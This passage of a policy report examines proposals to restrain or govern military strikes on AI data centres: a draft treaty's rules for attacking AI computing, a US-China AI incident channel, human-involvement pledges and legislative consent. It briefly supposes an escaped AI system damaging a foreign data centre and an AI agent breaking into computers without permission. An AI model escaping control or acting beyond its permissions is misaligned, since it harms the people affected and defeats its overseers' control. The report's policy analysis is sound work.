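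No UN body, government or ICRC office is publicly known to have proposed such a deal after the strikes of October 2026. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia* reports that RUSI's Joseph Jarnecki warned that the strikes set a dangerous precedent. The most prominent suggestion came from Mehdi Paryavi, a UN adviser and founder of the research organisation International Data Center Authority. In an interview for Euronews' *Data centres are the new front line* (2026), he discussed defence rather than restraint. According to Báo Mới's *Cố vấn LHQ*, a Vietnamese account of the interview, he wants Europe to build data centres more slowly, put them underground or in fortified buildings, and group them in planned zones that air defences can protect together.

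Grouping sites would make them cheaper to defend, but one successful attack could then destroy much more. Air-defence batteries are themselves military objectives, so placing them beside a civilian data centre brings lawful targets closer to the people the zone is meant to protect.

### A treaty that permits strikes

MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, has drafted rules for when states may attack AI computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains the full text of the proposed agreement and a commentary. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts work towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, and would be the first members of its governing Executive Council.

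The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a hundredth of what a recent leading model takes. Runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. Outside a monitored facility, nobody could keep more computing power than 16 H100 chips provide, which was worth roughly $500,000 in 2025. The agreement would also ban research that makes training more efficient.

Members enforce these limits by "Protective Actions". The table summarises the rules on them.

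| Question | Answer in the draft |
|---|---|
| What justifies an attack? | Credible evidence that someone is developing or deploying superintelligence in breach of the limits, or is about to |
| Who may be attacked? | Members, states that never joined and states that have left |
| What may the attacker do? | Sabotage AI work by cyberattack, seize chips, or use military force to disable or destroy AI hardware and facilities |
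| Who decides? | Any member, acting alone; the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards |
| What should come first? | Measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council, except in an emergency |
| What warning is due? | None before the attack; the attacker must publish its reasons, targets and conditions for stopping "at initiation or as soon as security permits" |
| May the victim hit back? | Not if the victim is a member and the attack was measured and met the other requirements |

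The attack must be necessary and proportionate, and must end once the danger has gone. The attacker may not use it to seize territory or change a government. These terms could reduce the risk of a wider war. If Arden announces exactly what it hit and what would make it stop, Corvia has less reason to fear an invasion. The draft also describes what should happen before and after an attack in much more detail than the proposals by Yudkowsky and by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang.

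#### How a dispute would run

Suppose Arden and Corvia are both members, and Arden suspects Corvia of a secret training run. Arden notifies Corvia and the Council. Corvia must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If Arden is not satisfied, it can ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. If the Council agrees, Corvia must let inspectors in within 24 hours. The process could take little more than a week.

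Arden does not have to wait for the process to finish before attacking. Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines in the hope that members would wait, but they concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. The Executive Council must also approve challenge inspections by consensus. If Corvia had a seat there, as China and the United States would, it could block an inspection of its own site, and Arden would have to choose between doing nothing and attacking.

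#### Objections to the draft

The draft lets one state decide alone to attack. Under the African Union's founding treaty, by contrast, members accept in advance that the union may intervene in cases of genocide or war crimes, but only if the union's assembly decides to. The draft also doesn't specify who inside the attacking state must approve an attack, so "a State Party" could mean a president who has consulted nobody. The article on Protective Actions doesn't mention nuclear weapons, although its proportionality requirement would rule them out in almost any realistic case.

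The ban on retaliation is most likely to fail right after an attack, when it is most needed. It applies only to attacks that meet the agreement's requirements, and Corvia would have to judge that while its data centre was burning. If Corvia believed that the evidence was false, it would consider itself free to retaliate. If the Council found months later that Corvia was right, it could impose sanctions on Arden or take away some of its chips, but the draft provides no compensation for the people harmed.

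The ban would not bind states outside the agreement, including any that had left it. Before leaving, members would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable their large chip clusters. Under the draft, former members could still be attacked if they later pursued superintelligence.

The protection for civilians is also loosely worded. Attackers are to minimise harm to them "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The law of armed conflict forbids an attack that would cause excessive civilian harm, even if the mission cannot succeed without it. The agreement would not override that law, but a commander might read it as permitting such an attack.

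Evidence of a breach could become harder to find each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is below the level that needs monitoring. They therefore want to ban research into such methods as well. But a few researchers with ordinary computers can break that ban without being detectable by satellite, so a government could end up deciding on an airstrike based on an informer's account of an algorithm.

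The draft also keeps existing chips in use, under supervision, so that people can keep benefiting from current AI. A state that decided to break out would therefore already have its hardware. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this could leave others little time to respond, whereas a state that first had to build a chip industry might need a decade or more. They think good monitoring and firm enforcement can make up for the shorter warning. But a government could claim an emergency and skip the peaceful steps more often when warning times are shorter.

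Some proposed alternatives would need less force. The United States and China could install switches in each other's chip clusters that would permanently disable the chips, or require several countries' approval for chips to keep running. A government could then stop a forbidden project without a military strike. But governments would also be tempted to use the switches as weapons in an unrelated crisis, and hackers would certainly look for them.

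Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, President Trump has since said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Without American and Chinese membership, the draft has no Council and no credible enforcement. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with smaller steps, including hotlines, sharing the locations of large data centres, and a joint pledge not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks or hospitals.

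### Slowing the decision

#### The US-China channel

Washington has announced one of those steps with Beijing. The two governments held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a separate channel for communicating about AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the next exchange was due by November. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

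Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two countries were setting up the channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. He also expected them to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. No one has publicly confirmed that the November round took place or that the channel works.

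In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that for the channel to work, each government must first require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on which ones to pass on to each other. He thought a likely case was an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country without anyone's permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested a threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

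The channel could prevent a strike if an escaped AI system in Arden damaged a Corvian data centre, because an early warning from Arden would give Corvia a reason to doubt that it was under attack. The channel would help much less after deliberate sabotage, because the guilty government could use it to lie. The announcement also contains no promise to leave the other side's data centres alone.

The channel may be weak because of where it sits in government. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who set up the dialogue, deal mainly with trade and finance, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Their officials would have to get a warning about military computing to commanders within minutes. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

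Having a line does not guarantee that anyone will answer it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. New disputes could also leave calls unanswered. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips abroad, and China objected. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi nevertheless called for more communication on AI risks. They may return to the subject at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they are expected to meet, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

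#### A human in every decision

Bessent said that Trump and Xi also agreed at the Shenzhen meeting that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview, he described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule for "major" military operations. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included it. The White House did put in writing President Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

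Neither country has offered a way to check the promise, and a breach would be almost impossible to detect from outside. "Involved" is also a low standard, because people could meet it by clicking "approve" on each target without examining it, which takes far fewer staff than a careful review. American forces reportedly struck about 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours with the help of AI. Buzatu calculates that reviewing even half that number for 15 to 30 minutes each would take 16 to 32 reviewers working eight-hour shifts, not counting lawyers and commanders.

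She proposes a more demanding test. The person who decides must be able to see the basis for the AI system's recommendation and how uncertain it is. That person must also have time to weigh military advantage against civilian harm, and the authority to refuse. The armed forces must record who reviewed what. An official could apply that test to a strike on a data centre today, without any agreement with China. The record would let investigators find out whether anyone had asked about the hospital.

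#### Notice of large training runs

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range missile, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. AI powers could similarly notify each other before large training runs. Companies already have to notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, so the paperwork is manageable.

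The missile agreement works because radar and satellites detect a launch whether or not anyone announced it. Nobody can see a training run from orbit, so a government could hide the important ones and announce the rest. A rival considering a preventive strike would also learn from an honest notice where to aim and roughly how long it had, a risk that missile notices do not carry. Notice would therefore be safest between states that had already promised not to attack each other's data centres.

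#### Declared limits and legislative consent

Besides drawing red lines to warn a rival what would provoke an attack, a government can declare what it will not attack, much as China promises not to use nuclear weapons first. The United States might promise never to strike a foreign data centre first in peacetime. It could make the promise without negotiation and withdraw it just as easily, so a rival would probably give it little weight without a law behind it.

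Congress could forbid the use of federal money for a first strike on another country's AI computing unless it had authorised the attack. Senator Markey's bill on the first use of nuclear weapons offers a model. The law would need an exception for an imminent attack, and it would have to define "imminent" tightly, or a president could use the exception for any feared AI breakthrough. It would also have to cover sabotage, since otherwise a president could order a cyberattack instead.

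This proposal needs no foreign government's agreement, but the president could veto it. A missile strike without Congress's consent would be obvious, while sabotage might stay hidden unless someone told the intelligence committees. Federal law penalises officials who spend money that Congress has not approved, but none is known to have been convicted. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would object that a threat is less believable if the legislature can block it.

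Germany shows that requiring parliamentary approval can work. Its parliament must normally approve armed deployments abroad before they begin. In an emergency the government may act first and seek approval afterwards, but it must end the operation if parliament refuses. That exception works for deployments lasting months, but parliament cannot undo a missile strike. A rule for strikes on data centres would therefore have to require consent beforehand, in a closed session if necessary.
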